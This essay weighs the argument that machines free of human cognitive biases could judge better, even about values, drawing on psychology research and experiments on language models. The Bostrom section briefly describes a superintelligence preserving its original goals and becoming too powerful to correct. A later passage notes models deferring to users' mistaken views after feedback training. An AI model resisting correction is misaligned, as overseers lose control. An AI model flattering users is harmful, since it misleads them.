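# Machine reasoners without human biases: better ideas, better judgement, and trust in matters of value

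## The proposal, and what is meant by bias

People make systematic errors of judgement, such as relying too heavily on the first number they hear and being more confident in their estimates than their knowledge justifies. Psychologists have documented errors like these since the early 1970s. Some philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded from that work that a machine without such habits of thought could find better ideas and make better decisions than people do. A few suggest that it could also make better value judgements, meaning judgements about what is good, right, fair or worth the sacrifice.

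Pieces of this argument turn up in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. Assembled, they make a chain of five premises:

1. Systematic errors damage human judgement.
2. A machine can lack those errors.
3. A reasoner that lacks them will have better ideas and make better judgements.
4. This advantage extends to value judgements.
5. People should therefore trust such a machine with value judgements.

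Many writers accept the early premises and reject the later ones. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) argues that algorithms tend to outperform human experts, partly because algorithms are often free from cognitive biases. But the paper is about prediction, where we can eventually check who was right. In *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, Koon (2025) agrees that people are unreliable reasoners but draws a lesson nearly opposite to the fifth premise. Koon wants AI tools that help a person compare options and question assumptions without supplying the conclusion.

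### Heuristics and biases

A person has a cognitive bias when their judgements depart systematically from a stated standard of good reasoning. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar account of bias in general. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) compares it with a rival account that treats bias as something every learner needs, which computer scientists call inductive bias. In the everyday sense, a hiring program is biased if it disadvantages women. A machine can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein points out that algorithms do not use mental shortcuts but can still perpetuate discrimination, because their inputs may reflect it.

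The founding text on cognitive biases is *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article in *Science* by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, that usually work well enough but sometimes produce severe errors. One is representativeness, where people judge, for example, how likely a shy, tidy man is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles their picture of one. Another is availability, where people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The third is anchoring, where people start from an initial number and end up too close to it.

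In a test of representativeness, subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half the subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the theorem for combining new evidence with prior frequencies, the odds that a sketch described an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher for the first half than for the second. The two halves gave essentially the same estimates. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, both put the chance at 0.5.

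In the simpler anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for subjects who started from 10, and 45 for those who started from 65. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given roughly the same answers, and the gap between them shows a bias whatever the true percentage was. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

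People can also supply their own anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from the result.

The anchoring effect has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions, and it stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. But the size varies considerably between studies, and the effect weakens or disappears when people merely see the anchor and aren't asked to compare anything with it. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues examined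 the effect in legal decisions, including those about damages and prison terms. In *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task*, people estimated the height of platforms in virtual reality. A more detailed scene made their estimates more accurate, but the estimates were still higher with high anchors than with low ones.

The cause of anchoring is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust away from the starting number and stop too soon, whereas *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for adjustment in a single direction. This matters for the second premise because, as long as psychologists disagree about the process behind a bias, nobody can work out from first principles whether a given machine shares it, and researchers have to run the experiment on the machine.

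Expertise only partly protects people from bias. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training avoid elementary mistakes, such as believing that black is due after a run of red at roulette, but make similar ones when the problem is less transparent. Both naive and sophisticated judges were overconfident. In most of the studies then available, when people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, the value fell outside it about 30 percent of the time.

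### Why evolution might favour a biased mind

Error management theory, as set out in *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), offers a reason why natural selection would leave people with faulty judgement. Any judgement made under uncertainty risks two kinds of error, a false alarm and a miss. If one kind has been far more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, selection should favour a mind that leans towards the less harmful error, even if it makes more errors in total.

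Their main example is an animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass. Suppose that correct responses cost nothing. The animal then does best to treat the shape as a snake whenever

P(evidence | snake) / P(evidence | stick) > [P(stick) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(snake) × cost of a miss]

The left side measures how much better the evidence fits a snake than a stick. Haselton and Nettle assume nine sticks for every snake, a loss of 1 for jumping away needlessly, and a loss of up to 50 for ignoring a real snake. With a loss of 50, the right side is (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 50), or 0.18, so the animal should jump even when the evidence fits a stick five times better than a snake. At the threshold, the chance of a snake is only about 2 percent, but the expected loss from ignoring it is 2 percent of 50, or 1, the same as the loss from a needless jump. Engineers set smoke detectors on the same reasoning.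 Human hearing seems to fit the pattern too, since people judge a sound that is growing louder, and so probably approaching, to be closer than an equally distant sound that is fading.

This explanation is incomplete, because an animal could know that the chance of a snake is 2 percent and jump anyway. Its behaviour would be cautious and its belief accurate. McKay and Efferson argue that error management theory explains biased beliefs only if something also limits the mind's capacity to hold accurate ones. A machine might not have that limit. If it stores its probabilities separately from its estimates of how harmful each error would be, it can act as cautiously as the situation requires without believing anything false.

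Evolutionary psychologists also dispute that the human mind is a mess. *Adaptive rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) sorts the evidence for bias into three sources. Some biases are side effects of heuristics that work well in most circumstances, and others arise because one kind of mistake does more harm than another. The rest appear only because experimenters pose problems in unnatural formats or score the answers against a questionable standard. The paper puts some cases of people ignoring prior frequencies, the error in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, in this last group. It also argues that selection rewards true beliefs only so far as they help an organism survive and reproduce, so a mind can be well designed by that measure and still fall short of logic or accuracy. This criticism weakens the first premise but does not refute it, because people do depart from standards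 of accuracy that they now care about, though less often than a list of named biases would suggest.

The evolutionary account also explains some biases better than others. It fits the fear of snakes, but it is harder to apply to anchoring, where an estimate can be too high or too low and neither error is obviously less harmful. Studies of other primates give some support to the idea of a shared inheritance. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* reports another departure from economic rationality that monkeys seem to share with people, despite large differences between individual animals. However, *Social hierarchy influences monkeys’ risky decisions* describes results on primate biases as inconsistent across studies.

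The second premise is intuitively appealing largely because computers, unlike people, did not inherit instincts such as a fear of snakes from their ancestors. But a machine can also acquire human habits by copying them, and language models learn by copying very large amounts of human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) warn that a system trained to imitate human thought may inherit its flawed assumptions. They suggest that an AI trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the action of spirits. They propose that systems learn from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measured results, such as exam scores or heart rates, instead of an expert's opinion. They are optimistic about where this leads. But if they are right, a machine can still have human biases, and whether it does depends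 greatly on how its makers train it.

### Bias and noise

Late in his career, Kahneman came to think that people blame too many errors on bias. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), the published version of his remarks at a 2017 conference, he said that most human errors are better seen as random noise, and he accepted some responsibility for people's habit of looking for a bias first. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same or equivalent cases. He told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that it caught his attention when he saw how widely insurance underwriters differed in judging exactly the same thing, and how little anyone knew about this variation.

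In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting arcade whose members share one rifle. If a team's shots all land in the same spot away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and an observer can predict where the next shot will go and look for a cause. If the shots are scattered all over the target, they are noisy, and the observer can't predict the next one.

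Both kinds of error enter a standard formula. Take many judgements and write each error as the judgement minus the true value. The bias, b, is the average error. Each error is then b plus some deviation d, and the deviations average to zero. The square of an error is b² + 2bd + d². Averaged over all the judgements, the middle term vanishes, which leaves

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the average of d², or the square of the standard deviation, and it measures the noise. Kahneman states the same formula as total error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

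Suppose two surveyors value houses, in thousands of pounds. The first has no bias, but her valuations scatter with a standard deviation of 10, so her mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. The second values houses too high by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so his mean squared error is 16 + 25 = 41. The biased surveyor is more accurate. He would gain more by removing his scatter, which would leave an error of 16, than by removing his bias, which would leave 25.

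So the third premise is false if it means that the less biased of two reasoners always judges better. A machine free of every known human bias could still judge worse than a person whose judgements are steadier. It is probably more common for a machine to judge better than a less biased person because the machine is steadier. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) describes algorithms as capable of bias but much less prone to noise than human decision-makers. This is most certain for a fixed formula, which always returns the same answer to the same inputs, whereas a language model's answers can vary between runs.

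Averaging changes the comparison because it reduces noise but not bias. The average valuation of five independent surveyors of the first kind has an error of 100/5 = 20. For five of the second kind, all sharing the same bias, the error is 16 + 25/5 = 21, so the unbiased group is slightly more accurate. Bias therefore matters more when a decision can draw on many independent opinions.

The formula penalises an overestimate and an equal underestimate alike, which is wrong when one does more harm than the other, as in judging the danger from a snake. It also needs a true value to measure errors against. Without one, an observer can still measure the scatter of repeated judgements of the same case, but not how far the centre of that scatter is from the truth. This is a serious restriction for value judgements, where people dispute what the true answer is or whether there is one, because accuracy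 may be hard to check even when consistency is easy to check.

Kahneman nevertheless extended the argument to values. He cited research in which clinicians made many predictions and researchers built a simple equation to forecast each clinician's judgements. The equation predicted the actual outcomes better than the clinician did. It was derived entirely from the clinician's judgements, so it probably did better because it applied the clinician's own approach without the random variation, or noise. Kahneman proposed that the same would hold for evaluation, the weighing of how good or bad outcomes are. A program that observed someone's choices could then choose better on that person's behalf, because it would be free of noise. He added that a robot with enough learning would be wiser than people, who frame their problems too narrowly.

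The proposal about choices is plausible, but its standard for a good choice is what the person already tends to choose. A program of this kind would serve a miser's preferences more consistently than the miser does, but it would not help him judge whether miserliness is a good way to live.

### Bostrom's early statement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the larger claim some years before, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. "To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit," he writes, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers. He means that where ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately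 than people can. He says the same of questions about which policies would lead to which results.

The claim about ethics depends on that opening condition, and the paper does not argue that it holds. Someone who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes rather than report facts can accept Bostrom's whole conditional without conceding anything about machines and ethics. The claim about policy is easier to defend, since policies have results that people can observe.

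Bostrom also anticipates a version of the fifth premise. He suggests that people could delegate many investigations and decisions to a superintelligence, including some about values. Those unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask it to estimate how they would have evaluated that outcome after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This is a more modest request than asking the machine what is good, because it keeps human judgement, in an improved form, as the standard. But nobody could check the estimate directly, because the long deliberation never takes place.

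Bostrom writes in the paper that artificial minds may find it easy to guard against some human errors and biases while running a greater risk of making a "mistake that not even the most hapless human would make". Kahneman similarly observed in an interview for the *Observer* (Adams, 2021, *Daniel Kahneman*) that when AI makes a mistake, it looks "completely foolish to humans or almost evil". A list of human biases that a machine lacks is therefore poor evidence of its overall accuracy, because the machine's own peculiar errors count just as much, and psychologists have had no reason to catalogue those.

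Bostrom's greater worry is about goals. He thinks it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and he expects it to keep them, since an agent that wants some result will see that changing its own aims makes the result less likely. This is reassuring only if the designers choose well, because a machine with badly chosen goals may be too powerful for anyone to correct. His example is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Such a machine could be free of cognitive bias, estimating every probability correctly and planning without error.

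## Whether any reasoner, human or machine, can be free of bias

The second premise is that a machine can lack the systematic errors that damage human judgement. If that means lacking every kind of bias, the premise is false. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained in 1980 that a learner needs an inductive bias, assumptions that let it draw conclusions about cases it has not seen. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses Mitchell's definition of inductive bias as anything other than the data that influences a system's conclusion.

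### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a learner has to work out which mushrooms on an island are poisonous. It can check whether a mushroom has a red cap, a ring on its stem, and spots. Three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of mushroom. A rule sorts every kind into poisonous or safe, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner with no inductive bias starts with all 256 and prefers none of them to any other. It then learns the truth about five kinds:

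| Red cap | Ring | Spots | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

Each observation eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five observations reduce 256 to 8. Those eight give the same answer for every kind in the table, and together they cover every possible combination of answers for the other three. For a red mushroom with both a ring and spots, four of the eight rules give "poisonous" and four give "safe", and the other two unseen kinds split the same way. The five observations therefore give the learner no reason to predict either answer for an unseen kind. Two more wouldn't help, because after seven kinds two rules would remain, and they would give opposite answers for the eighth.

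Most people looking at the table would guess that the red mushrooms are the poisonous ones, because they assume that the true rule is probably simple. A learner that considers only rules with at most one feature starts with 8 rules (everything is poisonous, nothing is, and two rules for each feature). The five observations leave one of these, so the learner can predict all three unseen kinds. But the prediction depends on the assumption as well as the data, because "Red mushrooms are poisonous unless they have both a ring and spots" fits the table equally well.

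In the textbook treatment *7.6 Limitations*, a learner that treats all rules as equally likely can at best memorise its examples. Learning is possible in practice because some rules are more likely than others in our world. The most common assumption is that the simplest rule that fits the examples is the most likely to be right, but which rule is simplest depends on the language the learner uses to state them. If a language had a single word for "red, but without both a ring and spots", the odd rule about mushrooms would be as short as the obvious one.

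An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some possible rules over others. It need not be an error, because good reasoning does not require treating every possible rule as equally likely. A cognitive bias, by contrast, departs from a standard of good reasoning. Mitchell's argument does not show that a machine must be prone to cognitive biases such as anchoring or overconfidence, but it does show that no machine can generalise from the evidence alone. Anyone who trusts a machine's predictions is also trusting assumptions that came from its designers or its training.

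How much a learner has to assume depends on how much data it can get. Griffiths contrasts a newborn gazelle, which runs shortly after birth, with a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error. People can't wait for thousands of examples before they recognise a tiger, so they need strong, accurate assumptions. Engineers can often collect more data, which they have usually found easier than devising good assumptions. A machine may therefore need to assume less than a person does, but it still has to assume something. Even if mushrooms differed in only 30 yes/no features, there would be more than a billion possible kinds, and the machine would need assumptions to classify the many it had never seen.

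### When a biased rule predicts better

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that a rough rule can be more accurate than a thorough method even when information and computation are unlimited, so a lack of time or brainpower is not the only reason to use one.

Their main example is a rule called take-the-best, which can be used to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants. A reasoner using it ranks the clues by how often each one, taken alone, has pointed to the larger city, then goes down the list to the first clue on which the two cities differ. If that clue is having a football team in the top league, the reasoner picks the city with the team and ignores the remaining clues.

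Across 20 prediction tasks, including social, biological and economic ones, take-the-best was more accurate on average than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the cases used to build it more closely than take-the-best did, but was less accurate on new ones. Gigerenzer's group had asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result, and the audiences consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

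The explanation uses the formula in which mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, this time applied to a method of learning. If one method is given many different samples of data, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. A third term covers randomness in the events themselves, which no method can remove. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also fits the chance features of whichever sample it gets.

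Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with an invented cubic temperature curve. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings from it and fitted polynomials of different degrees. A quadratic is biased because it can't reproduce a cubic, but it predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, which is unbiased because it can reproduce the cubic exactly. Thirty noisy readings are too few to estimate the degree-10 polynomial's eleven coefficients accurately.

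A simple rule still relies on assumptions about the world. Take-the-best did worse than a version of itself that allowed for overlap between the clues in one artificial environment, but better in another. More data also reduces the variance of a flexible method, so a machine that has learned from millions of comparable cases usually has less reason to ignore information. And the results concern rules that ignore some of the evidence, so they don't show that it helps anyone to be swayed by something that isn't evidence, such as a number from a wheel of fortune.

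### Biases as savings of time and effort

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend human judgement on a different ground. They start from the fact that thinking takes time and mental effort that a person could spend on something else. The best strategy for a mind with limited resources is then the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting judgement − expected cost of reaching it

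A strategy that is best by this measure can still produce systematic errors. Suppose that someone's first guess is 40 units too high, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the effort of making an adjustment is as undesirable as 4 units of error. The first three adjustments remove 20, 10 and 5 units, so each is worth making. The fourth would remove only 2.5 units, which is too little to justify the effort. The person should therefore stop after three, with an estimate that is still 5 units too high. This would look like anchoring to a psychologist who saw only the answers.

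Lieder and Griffiths think that many anchoring effects are consistent with a trade-off of this kind. In their model, people try out adjustments and accept or reject them partly by chance, so adjustment need not run in a single direction. The account fits less well with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, because higher stakes should make further thought worthwhile. Evidence from research on planning is more favourable. People achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, although they agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time.

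One weakness of the approach is that a researcher who finds a mismatch can revise the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes until the behaviour looks sensible. Lieder and Griffiths build such revisions into their method, though they ask that the assumptions fit the available evidence. They also say it is too early to know how close people come to making the best use of their resources. But if they are even partly right, some of the errors in the first premise result from saving time and effort, and removing them would take more time and effort than it was worth.

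*Why we need biased AI (2022)* takes this as a reason to build human cognitive biases into learning machines. Griffiths's earlier article suggests a reply. He traces the distinctive features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication that machines need not share. The language model GPT-3 learned from more text than a person could say in 5,000 years of nonstop speech. Engineers can add processors to a machine and copy what it has learned directly into another.

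If each adjustment in the example above carried a penalty of 0.01 units for a machine, it should make eleven of them and stop about 0.02 too high. A good solution may also take a different form for a machine than for a person. Mathematicians have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, and their methods fit in a booklet. A computer may do better with the table, even though the booklet is better for a person.

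Griffiths acknowledges that some machines face limits like ours. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth has to learn from few examples and make decisions on its own. Ordinary systems are limited too, because computation costs money and users don't like to wait. Machines will therefore probably still need shortcuts, but the best ones are likely to differ from ours.

### What "free of human biases" can mean

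A workable definition of freedom from bias has to name a bias and a kind of task. For example, a machine is free of anchoring when estimating percentages if its estimates are the same on average whether it is first shown the number 10 or 65. More generally, the feature that misleads people should not systematically change the machine's answers. Researchers can test for this without knowing how the machine works, and sometimes without knowing the right answer.

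This is a coherent goal for a machine, and Mitchell's argument does not rule it out. Reaching it would be a modest achievement, since a machine could pass every such test and still judge badly for other reasons. A machine that differs from people can also still be biased. If its estimates moved *away* from an irrelevant number by as much as human estimates move towards it, the machine would lack the human bias but have an equally large one of its own.

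### Early experiments on language models

Most of the recent experiments have used language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from well-known psychology experiments. It got six right, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make. After reading a description of a politically active woman called Linda, it judged that she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When choosing between gambles, it showed three of the six human biases that Binz and Schulz looked for, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes over risky ones worth slightly more on average.

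Binz and Schulz were cautious about these results, because the famous problems were probably in GPT-3's training text. In one problem, the task is to choose which of four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, to turn over to test the claim that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 answered correctly, but when the researchers listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

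To reduce this problem, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave people and a series of OpenAI models 150 new puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is 40 cents, but the right one is 20 cents.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
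|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The early models made the human error more often as they improved, since the smallest ones often failed to understand the question. The error then disappeared within a few model releases. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but this does not fully explain their success, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right when the researchers told it to give only a short answer.

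A model that stops making a human error may make other mistakes instead. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell from 80 to 29 percent. Its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent, while other mistakes rose from 15 to 43 percent.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

These models are now several generations old. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive thinking and credit slow deliberation with correcting them. If a machine's reasoning works like human deliberation, more reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

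Kraishan used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Besides anchoring and availability, these were:

- framing, or choosing differently when the same outcome appears as a gain or as a loss
- loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains
- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it
- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes

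Each scenario had one version with the biasing feature and one without, and the model answered both on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, asking those that could reason at length to stay within limits ranging from 0 to 8,192 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). With ten answers to each question under each condition, the experiment took 12,350 calls to the models. The score was

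bias = k × (mean answer with the feature − mean answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction psychologists expect of people. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

| Bias | Mean score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction in all seven |
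| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven, but unreliable across scenarios |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven, but unreliable across scenarios |
| Escalation | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven, but unreliable across scenarios |
| Availability | −0.035 | No reliable effect |

Reasoning did not reduce the bias. Ignoring direction, the reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 larger than those of the matched models without reasoning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The bias did not reliably shrink in any model as the model used more tokens, and anchoring was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the reduction fell just short of statistical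 significance.

The reversals are harder to interpret. Kraishan counts a shift in either direction as a bias, because the two versions of a scenario are supposed to contain the same relevant information. That seems right for framing, the only reversal that was statistically reliable. But Kraishan also remarks that one would expect the loss-aversion result from a chooser who simply maximised the average payoff. If so, the two versions of those scenarios differ in a way that should affect such a chooser's decision, and the large negative score may not measure an error.

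The experiment also used only five scenarios, which are few to generalise from, so the consistent reversals in three rows of the table are only suggestive. The models also reasoned much less than they were allowed to. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 even with a limit of 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, but no combination of model, scenario and limit averaged more than about 3,400 tokens. All seven models are now behind the frontier. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a little extra reasoning removes bias, but it doesn't show what much longer reasoning in a stronger model would do.

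### Famous problems in disguise

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) seems at first to contradict Kraishan's paper. It reported in June that the latest commercial models no longer make the mistakes that earlier ones made on classic tests of bias, but it mentions this in a single sentence and gives no figures. Avena, Bet and Busoni also measured performance on famous probability paradoxes, and the models solved almost all of them nearly perfectly in their original wording.

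The models may simply have recognised the puzzles. When Avena and colleagues changed the story but kept the mathematics, average performance fell by more than 20 percent. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzles, so the fall probably understates the effect of familiarity. But a puzzle can also be harder to follow in its new form, so familiarity may not explain the whole fall.

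The problem is especially clear in one of their puzzles, a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart, so he chooses at random from the other doors that hide a sheep. The door he opens reveals the ordinary sheep.

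At the start, each door was equally likely to hide the golden sheep. If the contestant picked the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host had two sheep to choose from and would reveal the ordinary one half the time. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely to be behind the contestant's own door as behind the other closed one, and the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

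ChatGPT-4's earlier success may also partly reflect familiarity. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles, but many kept the structure of the originals. They found that davinci-003 went from 2 to 92 percent correct on one type after it was shown two solved examples, because it could find the answer by repeating a number from the question. A model can therefore solve new puzzles of this sort by learning the template.

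Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, with and without explicit reasoning, on 50 ordinary textbook problems and 20 counterintuitive ones, including disguised versions of classic problems and new ones the team wrote. The average score was 0.96 on the ordinary problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, still reached 0.84 on the counterintuitive set. ChatGPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 were the newest models in any of these experiments, and their successors may well do better.

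Explicit reasoning generally helped on the counterintuitive problems, unlike in Kraishan's scenarios. This is probably because a probability problem has a calculation that shows the tempting answer is wrong. When a manager has to estimate something after seeing an irrelevant number, there may be no step in the reasoning that reveals the mistake. If this is right, longer reasoning will remove more bias where a model can check its answer than where it has to rely on judgement.

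### Where the biases come from

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier research, traces cognitive biases in language models to three sources. The most obvious is human text, since people's mistakes leave patterns in the writing that a model learns to predict. A model can acquire a human bias this way without having the limits on time or memory that may explain it in people.

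The model's architecture is another source of bias. Most language models use causal masking, which means they process each word using the words before it but not those after it. When a question lists two options, the model can therefore use the first when processing the second, but not the reverse. This can make the order of the options matter even if nothing in the training text favours one position.

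Developers can add biases to a model when they adjust it with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the raters share a bias, training can strengthen it. They may also prefer answers that agree with them, which is one suggested reason why models tend to give way to a user's mistaken opinion. Avena and colleagues found that adding a wrong answer to the question reduced performance by 11 percent on average. The reduction was 34 percent when the wrong answer came with a faulty argument from another model, and no model was immune.

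This later training can reduce biases as well as add them. Hagendorff and colleagues saw human errors fade between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whereas Kraishan cites research by Itzhak and colleagues in which training a model to follow instructions introduced biases it had previously lacked. Kraishan suggests that the reversed biases may have appeared because developers trained models too hard to sound rational, though the experiment did not test this.

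These sources limit what anyone can infer about machines in general. A system that learns a game by playing against itself has no human text or raters to copy, so evidence of anchoring in language models has little bearing on it. For language models, the second premise has to be tested for each model and each bias. At present it is true of some biases and false of anchoring in the models Kraishan tested.

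### Errors that people seldom make

Some of the errors in these experiments have no close human counterpart. Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that 15 percent of a city's cabs were blue and 85 percent green, then asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20 percent. Song and colleagues describe research in which earlier information interfered with a model's recall of later updates much more than it does in people.

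Sensitivity to the order of options is a less clear-cut case, since order can sway people too, but the effect in some models is very large. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were already old by 2026: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models compared two items, between 30 and 66 percent of their choices depended on which item came first. On multiple-choice opinion questions, they chose the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, when chance would give about 37 percent. A person who asked one of these models for an opinion would often have received an answer that depended on the order of the options.

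Warnings against bias made the models much less likely to favour the first option, but slightly worse on a set of problems that included anchoring. Huang and colleagues then identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each family of biases and subtracted it while the model was working, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama's other abilities barely declined, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of general ability when the researchers corrected its biases of judgement. The patterns were almost unrelated across models, so engineers would probably have to find them separately for each one.

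## Judgements that can be checked against outcomes

The third premise is that a reasoner without people's systematic errors will have better ideas and make better judgements. The claim about judgements is easiest to test where the outcome eventually becomes known, such as whether a defendant on bail commits a crime or which candidate wins an election. Psychologists were comparing people with machines on such questions in the 1950s, when the machine was usually an equation.

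### Formulas and experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. When both methods start from the same test results, life history and interviewer's ratings, any difference in accuracy must come from how the expert and the procedure combine the facts.

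Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In 1979, Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reviewed the research that followed. One task was to predict how professors would rate students who had just earned a PhD, using numbers such as the students' graduate school entrance exam scores. On tasks like this, equations with the best-fitting weights did better than expert intuition.

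Dawes then presented evidence that the weights didn't have to be good. Equations that gave every factor equal weight also beat the experts. His best-known example, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), has only two factors. It predicts that a couple are happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In a colleague's data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite. The rule was therefore right about 40 couples, whereas calling every couple happy would have been right about 30.

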